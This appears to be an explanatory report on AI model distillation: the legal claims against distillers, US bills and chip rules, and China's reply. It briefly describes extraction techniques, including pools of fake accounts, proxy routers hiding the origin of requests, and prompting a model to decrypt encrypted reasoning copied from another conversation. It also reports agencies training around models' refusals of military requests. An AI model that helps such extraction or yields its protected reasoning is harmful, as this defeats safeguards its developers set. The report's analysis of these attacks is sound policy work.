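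### Whether answers can reveal a trade secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. To win a claim, the owner must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Claude's weights and training methods probably qualify as trade secrets, but its ordinary answers don't, because Anthropic sells them to the public.

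The accusers' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants hired a hacker who collected 43 million life-insurance quotes from Compulife's public website, and they used the quotes to build a competing service. Although any visitor could request a quote, a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to use a bot to collect far more quotes than a person could. The court confirmed in 2024 that the collection had been improper.

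The comparison fails because someone who collects enough quotes has a copy of the database, while a developer who collects Claude's answers never has a copy of Claude's weights, however many answers it collects. The student model's own weights are different from Claude's. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that answers collected in bulk can stand in for the secrets behind them, which no court has yet accepted, according to Variant.

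Tiwari also notes that Compulife gave visitors only implied permission for ordinary use, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send requests. This difference would help a company that bought access in its own name, but not one that Anthropic had banned or refused to serve. Trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as improper means, and inventing thousands of customers fits that definition well. Anthropic would still have to show that the company used those invented customers to obtain a secret.

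Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because companies withhold it from every customer. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that full private reasoning would change the case, but that there was no evidence distillers could obtain it. By the end of September, Anthropic had conceded that some attempts had succeeded, and OpenAI had described one method. Playtech reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and prompted the model to decrypt and transcribe it.

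A defendant could reply that OpenAI's own service supplied the text. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI accepts that the operators did not hack its systems or break its encryption. The defendant could also argue that the original protection was inadequate, because OpenAI's own test attacks often got past it. But the law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones, and OpenAI both encrypted the reasoning and repaired the weakness after finding it. The claim is arguable, though OpenAI would also have to show that the traces had commercial value because they were secret. Its own experiment with exact traces gives only mixed evidence of this.

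Unlike a contract claim, a successful trade-secret claim could reach a developer that bought stolen reasoning from a reseller, provided the developer knew or should have known how the reseller had obtained it.

Tiwari wants Congress to extend the idea of improper means to cover large-scale extraction by paying customers who set out to replicate a competitor's model. Sokhansanj opposes creating new rights over model outputs, partly because they would let leading companies learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from them. The case for a new right seems weak against the covert campaigns, since deception already gives companies other claims. A new right would matter more against an American competitor that pays openly under its own name.

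### Fake accounts, false names and stolen keys

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under it without owning its model's answers or proving that anyone trained on them. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. An ordinary customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers may therefore breach a contract without committing a computer crime.

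Variant notes that courts in cases about automated data collection have accepted that returning after a service revokes access, including through fake accounts, can break the CFAA. Alibaba allegedly did this by moving its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic would need to prove that Alibaba controlled both pools and knew that the ban applied to the company, not just to particular accounts. A letter telling Alibaba to stay away would settle the second point.

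The legal question is simpler when credentials are stolen. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' details on a public state website to extract protected records. A developer that used a stolen API key would be in much the same position. Sharing an honestly opened subscription looks more like an ordinary breach of terms.

OpenAI's memo to the House committee on China described conduct that could support such a claim. According to Just Security, the memo said that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions using third-party routers that disguised where requests came from. If OpenAI can prove this, it doesn't have to prove that any DeepSeek model learned from its answers.

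A company suing under the CFAA must also show at least $5,000 of "loss", and courts disagree about what counts. Some require harm to the computer system itself, which a distiller rarely causes. Others also count the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening defences, which would easily exceed $5,000 for campaigns of this size.

Prosecutors might also use the wire fraud law, which covers schemes to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically. Collecting free credits under hundreds of invented names fits that description fairly well. The case is harder against a developer that lies about its identity but pays full price, because prosecutors would have to show that a model's answers count as property and that the lie mattered to the seller. Anthropic's identity checks and its refusal to sell in China would help show that the lie mattered.

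State-law claims also tend to depend on deception. A court dismissed a claim that Meta had unjustly enriched itself by copying books, because copyright law already covered the complaint. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, copyright law did not preempt a similar claim, because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had engaged in misrepresentation and bypassed safeguards as well as copying. Claims that a distiller interfered with a company's servers are weaker, since the servers exist to handle paid requests.

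### What courts have decided, and the difficulty of suing in China

No US court appears to have ruled on whether one AI developer unlawfully distilled another's model. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that model developers had enforced their terms by suspending accounts but had not sought damages or a court order. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit by the day after its first accusations.

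The closest cases involve conduct other than training on a rival's models. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. That suit was about former employees and source code. Another lawsuit alleged that someone had stolen trade secrets by using prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, but the parties settled before the court considered the merits.

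Even companies that negotiate a contract can disagree about what it allows. Fastcase, which licenses legal data, sued the AI company Alexi for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to stop it using the data for its generative-AI product.

A case against a Chinese developer would be harder. The plaintiff would first have to prove who was behind accounts that a proxy network was designed to disguise. It would also have to show the defendant's lawyers some of its evidence, which could reveal how it detects extraction. The best proof of what went into a model is probably on the developer's own computers, but Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

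Winning a lawsuit might achieve little. Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, and Variant expects US companies' judgments to be almost impossible to collect. Alibaba is more exposed than a start-up such as Moonshot because it has investors and business interests in the United States. A court order also can't recall weights that a developer has already released. American companies that build on those weights have usually made no agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI, so contract law offers little recourse against them.

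An American defendant would make a much better test case. Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and a US court could order xAI to produce its training records. Such a case would also show whether the ban on training is enforceable by itself, because nobody has accused xAI of using false accounts. The bills now before Congress target foreign developers, so they would not change the law that applies to xAI.

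### Whether the companies' own rules restrain competition

Companies are generally free to choose their customers. A federal court rejected the analytics company hiQ's argument that LinkedIn was breaking competition law by denying it access to public profiles. But Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are more suspicious when a company will sell to anyone who promises not to compete. In 2024 a court refused to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that LinkedIn had given better API access to companies that made such promises.

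A distiller who challenged Anthropic's terms on competition grounds would have to show that the terms harmed competition as a whole, not just one competitor. That is difficult when several companies sell similar models. The challenge would be stronger if a start-up could show that every leading developer imposed a similar ban, leaving it no comparable model to learn from. Anthropic's terms would be easier to defend if they banned only the training of competing models. They prohibit building any competing product or service, which, read literally, covers a software company that trains no model but uses Claude to write a rival program.

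Competition law also limits how closely AI companies can work together against extraction. Sharing the technical signs of a fake account carries little risk, since it doesn't harm honest competitors. The risk grows if companies agree on which customers to refuse, what terms to impose or how much to charge. For example, an agreement not to serve developers of open-weight models could keep out new competitors as well as distillers.

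Sokhansanj favours a limited safe harbour for sharing information, possibly based on an existing antitrust exemption for cybersecurity. Congress had extended that exemption only to 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal. It is also unclear whether distillation through a paid account counts as a cybersecurity threat. A workable rule would let companies share evidence of fraud but leave each to decide separately whether to close an account. It should also give wrongly flagged customers a way to appeal.

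## How governments have responded

No government appears to have penalised a company for training on a competitor's model. The United States has done the most, but by early December 2026 its response consisted mainly of reports, warnings, voluntary advice and bills that Congress had not passed. The one new binding rule, which took effect in November, limits the chips that Chinese developers can rent abroad, whether or not they train on rivals' models.

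| Date | US measure | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House select committee's report on DeepSeek | published | nobody |
| April 2026 | White House memo on distillation | in effect | federal agencies, but no company |
| April 2026 | H.R. 8283 | approved by a House committee | nobody yet |
| June 2026 | over 100 additions to the Entity List | not made | nobody |
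| July 2026 | threat of financial sanctions | not carried out | nobody |
| August 2026 | BLADE Act | introduced in the Senate | nobody yet |
| September 2026 | advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | published | nobody |
| October 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act | proposed in the House | nobody, and its standards would be voluntary |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department rule on remote access to chips | in force since 19 November | exporters of advanced chips |
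| December 2026 | three chip measures in the annual defence bill | cleared by congressional leaders, not passed | nobody yet |

### A report, a memo and an advisory

In its April 2025 report, the House select committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the House, so the report had no legal force. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, co-sponsored the main House bill on extraction a year later.

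On 23 April 2026 Kratsios sent his memo to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised in the memo to share what it knew about foreign campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable, a commitment Uren called "borderline funny". This is the only commitment that concerns penalties, and the government can keep it without imposing any.

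The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The September advisory carried out part of the memo. It named six companies, described their methods and recommended defences, but American developers may ignore the recommendations and the six companies face no penalty. It matters for policy mainly because three agencies publicly accused specific companies, which makes later sanctions easier to justify. The errors in its lists of models would matter more if the government used those lists as a basis for punishment.

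### H.R. 8283

The House's main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously a week later, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* lists 21 cosponsors, including two Democrats. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

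As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign organisations had extracted capabilities from closed American models, and which had supplied the false accounts. The Commerce Department would report to Congress and publish advice on defences within 210 days. The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List. The president would be allowed, but not required, to freeze offenders' assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first assessment would be due in June 2027.

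The bill as introduced requires the Entity List vote only for organisations identified in later, routine assessments, which cover attacks that happen after the first assessment is complete. Read literally, the text would not require the committee to vote on the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. The optional sanctions would still cover them, and the Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law.

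The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must involve getting around access controls, using false credentials, or breaching terms that forbid training on the closed model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the number and pattern of requests, or from how well their timing fits another model's development. They would therefore not have to prove that a finished model had learned from the answers.

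This definition depends more on nationality than on deception. It covers only foreign organisations and people, so xAI would be exempt. A university in Canada or France, as well as one in China, could count as an attacker if it trained on a model's answers against the owner's terms, even if it bought the answers openly and published its experiment. The bill treats training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate research. It does not define "United States person", so the status of a foreign student at an American university is unclear. It also provides no procedure for challenging a place on the public list.

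In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the bill to cost $35 million through 2031, including the pay of five full-time employees. It expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. American businesses would have to check for and refuse sanctioned customers, but the office expects this to cost them well below $214 million a year, the threshold for a major burden on the private sector.

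Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the public record does not yet show how important distillation is to any particular developer, which is why it considers the assessment valuable. An official finding could fill this gap if the agencies had evidence from inside the companies, but a second report based on the number of exchanges would have the same weakness as the first.

### Two later bills

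The Senate's counterpart is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 August with one more senator from each party. It went to the Banking Committee, which is chaired by one of those two additional senators, Tim Scott. The bill's official statement of purpose is almost identical to that of H.R. 8283.

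Accounts differ on whether the BLADE Act would require the government to impose penalties or only allow it to. The press release from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), describes the bill as authorising export controls and financial sanctions. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Treasury departments would be "tasked with imposing" them on every listed organisation. This matters because a president who must impose sanctions cannot offer to withhold them in return for better behaviour.

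The third proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would penalise nobody. Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, put it forward in October (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open developers rely on. That definition could be the most useful part of the bill, because companies now use the term in incompatible ways.

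Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to twelve months behind for "5 to 10%" of the spending, and could speed up and overtake once the American market falters. This assumes that Chinese developers could spend much more if they wanted to. The shortage of chips suggests otherwise for companies such as Moonshot, which had to stop taking subscribers because it lacked computing capacity.

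Any of these bills not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them under new committee leaders, because Democrats won control of both houses in November.

### Sanctions threatened but not imposed

The government can already punish a named company through the Entity List or financial sanctions. In mid-June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, including DeepSeek. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

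The threat of sanctions returned with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Quartz (2026) reported that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of foreign models that steal from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them". The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of using an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. By early December there was no sign that the Treasury had sanctioned Moonshot or any other developer over distillation.

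The administration was also defending open-weight models that week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open models that American businesses use. Sanctions on Moonshot could still affect Americans who build on its open weights.

The government was also divided over how hard to press China on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Anthropic had not yet accused Alibaba by 11 May, and some of the approvals may have come before the White House memo.

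President Trump acknowledged the disagreement in November, when reporters asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping chips reach China. According to the US-funded broadcaster VOA, he said one camp was friendlier and the other was willing to risk a confrontation, and that both positions were acceptable.

### The November rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department published its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Earlier controls dealt mainly with chips shipped to China, and Chinese developers had got around them by renting computing power in other countries. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), anyone exporting advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau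 or certain other countries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. VOA equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked centres that work as one. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre does not provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the Chinese use.

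DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 older Nvidia chips, which come to about 32 million units, or 2.7 times the limit. About 760 of those chips would stay within the limit, and the same final run would have taken about five months on them instead of two. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips for modest training runs, and easily enough to fine-tune a model on extracted answers. The rule mainly restricts large pretraining runs and long reinforcement learning (RL) runs.

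The department also announced that an older rule had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the data centre's main remote user. It told companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Exporters need new licences for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and, with some exceptions, for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

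None of this prevents a Chinese developer from sending requests to Claude. The same rule also abolished an export control on the weights of advanced closed models. That control was part of a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

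### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members try to attach proposals that might fail on their own. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip measures to the bill on 3 December. Leaders expected to release the bill's full text within days, but neither house had passed it.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other makers from selling China their newest chips for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to such chips. An earlier version, which Lau and colleagues describe, would have made the sales ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would limit sales of chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the limits to foreign manufacturers too.

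Lawmakers also circulated language from the BLADE Act in November as a possible addition. Eastland names only the three chip measures as having cleared the final negotiations. Unless leaders add the BLADE language, Congress will respond to China's progress by restricting the supply of chips without making extraction itself punishable.

### China's reply

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations since April. PBS News reported that a Chinese spokesman responded to the White House memo by urging the United States to "respect facts, discard prejudice, stop suppressing China's technological development".

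Chinese officials were less absolute in private talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. They called distillation a standard technique but said they were open to acting on proven theft, according to the Reuters review. Washington could test the offer by presenting evidence on one company. The offer would mean little if Beijing counted only the taking of model weights as theft, since no American developer accuses the Chinese companies of that.

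China hardened its public position after Bessent's threat. On 27 July its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The ministry said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It threatened "all necessary measures" if US action substantially harmed China's interests, but did not specify them.

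*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, points out a tension in this statement between the ministry's flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models and its argument that distillation was widespread in both countries. The denial also conflicts with Alibaba researchers' account of training Qwen models on material generated by GPT-4. The ministry could more plausibly have said that Chinese companies distil as others do, and that Washington has not proved fraud.

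The ministry also argued that Chinese models had appeared at about the same time as leading American ones. This is a fair reply to the claim that K3 depended on Fable, but it does not rule out training on older Claude models.

Beijing treats the chip rules as a separate, broader grievance. In July it called the proposed chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two countries. He again promised "necessary measures", VOA reported.

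The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to hold talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The summit appears to have produced no agreement on distillation. American enforcement on chips continued afterwards, and on 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

### Other governments

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom seems to have acted against unauthorised distillation, and there is no sign of action elsewhere, despite the State Department's warnings to foreign governments. The British and Japanese AI safety institutes have tested Chinese models for dangerous abilities, which is a separate issue from how developers trained them.

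The rule that comes closest to addressing distillation is an EU disclosure requirement. Under the AI Act, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training material, and the European Commission's template includes questions about whether they used text generated by other models and which ones. The requirement also covers models that anyone may download. It does not forbid distillation, but a developer that distilled Claude would have to either name it, which would give Anthropic evidence for a lawsuit, or leave it out and risk a penalty for a false summary.

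The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the MATCH Act, part of America's chip curbs on China, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most important chipmaking machines, got 19% of its revenue from China in the first nine months of 2026.

### Whether to sanction named companies

Supporters of penalties argue that American companies cannot stop extraction by themselves, because Chinese developers gain a great deal from it and lose little when Anthropic closes their accounts. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) also wants H.R. 8283 passed because it sees distillation as a way around chip controls. Just Security recommends escalating in stages, starting with the Entity List and ending, if necessary, with a freeze on a company's assets and dealings with Americans. It also recommends keeping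 the sanctions optional so that the government can use them to bargain.

Uren doubts that this would work. He agrees that acting against named companies is more promising than general measures, and notes Anthropic's point that Alibaba has American investors and operations. But he thinks the United States lacks the leverage to change China's AI industry much, and that Trump is unlikely to risk the wider trade relationship over distillation. Events up to December mostly support him, since the June listings did not happen and the July threats led to no sanctions. The November rule shows that the administration will sometimes anger Beijing just before a summit, but if Doshi is right, it did so only because of a scandal over chips.

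A penalty deters extraction only if a company can avoid it by stopping. Let $B$ be what the company expects to gain by continuing, $C$ the cost of the penalty, $p$ the chance of the penalty if it continues, and $q$ the chance if it stops. Stopping pays when

$$(p - q)\,C > B$$

Suppose continued extraction is worth $200 million to a developer and sanctions would cost it $1 billion. If the chance of sanctions is 50% when it continues and 10% when it stops, stopping reduces its expected loss from sanctions by $400 million. That is more than the extraction is worth, so the threat deters it. If the chance after stopping is 40% instead, stopping reduces the expected loss by only $100 million, and the developer does better to continue.

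If Anthropic is right, the Entity List failed to deter two of the accused companies from extracting from Claude. The Commerce Department had added SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for reasons unrelated to distillation. The listing gave them no reason to leave American models alone, because doing so would not have gotten them off the list. A listing specifically for extraction, with a clear way to get off the list, might work better.

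Listing a company would also not directly block extraction. It restricts sales of American technology to the company, but the former Commerce official Kevin Wolf pointed out that querying a model through an API is not an export. A freeze on all dealings would be much stronger, but would also harm Americans more. Cursor, for example, might need a government licence to keep building on Kimi. Just Security acknowledges that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for companies that have built on Chinese open-weight models, and recommends exemptions and time to adjust.

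### Identity checks and tighter chip controls

Governments could instead require companies that sell access to models, including cloud providers, to verify their customers. Chinese buyers have learned to get past existing checks. Uren describes suppliers of foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and agents who travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to pass the checks in person. According to Seth, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said in July that the company was closing "on the order of millions" of accounts linked to distillation each week. If that figure is right, having people check every suspicious account would be impractical. Stricter checks would still raise the cost of each account, but they would also burden honest customers.

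The bill as introduced also has a gap in how it treats suppliers of false accounts. It defines them as foreign organisations anywhere, but the government would be asked to identify only those that are also "entities of concern". A reseller in Singapore that sells accounts to Chinese developers might not count as one if it neither takes orders from China nor extracts anything itself.

Others want to put pressure on distillers by controlling their access to advanced chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the White House memo needs a further policy linking that access to extraction. One such policy would refuse chip licences to companies that extract from rivals' models and grant them to companies that stop.

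A ban on all Chinese developers would also punish companies that don't copy rivals' models. ByteDance, whose founder reportedly banned its AI division from distilling competitors' models, faces the same limit on rented chips as Moonshot. In the formula, such a ban raises $q$ along with $p$. It may be good policy if the aim is to slow Chinese AI development, but it gives no developer a reason to stop copying, and it removes the option of offering chips in return for stopping.

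Limits on chipmaking machines affect even more companies that have nothing to do with AI. The Hindustan Times article warns that the MATCH Act would prevent expansion at the Chinese factories that make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It also predicts that the law would speed up China's development of its own machines. Local suppliers have already raised their share of sales in China from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

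### The case for restraint

In *The distillation panic*, Lambert warned that broad rules against distillation would hurt American researchers and developers of open models. Much of their work depends on text from stronger models, and they have fewer lawyers than the companies whose terms they might be breaking.

H.R. 8283 applies only to foreign organisations and excludes authorised training, which answers the most direct part of Lambert's concern. But Americans often work with foreign researchers, and many build on Chinese models that sanctions could make risky to use. Companies might also tighten access for everyone to show that they were taking the problem seriously.

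The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill with amendments. It notes that the US government itself distils models it has bought or licensed, and that agencies have a reason to train around refusals, because commercial models refuse up to 98% of some kinds of military request. It considers this distillation legitimate, unlike extraction through fraud, and calls on Congress to write the distinction into the law.

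Clarifying competition law would help American developers without penalising anyone. Just Security reports that companies share little information about distillers because they are unsure what the law allows. The article author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress.

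Congress could also address much of Lambert's objection by narrowing the definition of an attack to exclude breach of terms but keep false credentials and evasion of access controls. The law would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot, but would no longer cover a French or Canadian researcher who bought a model's answers under their own name and published what they did with them.
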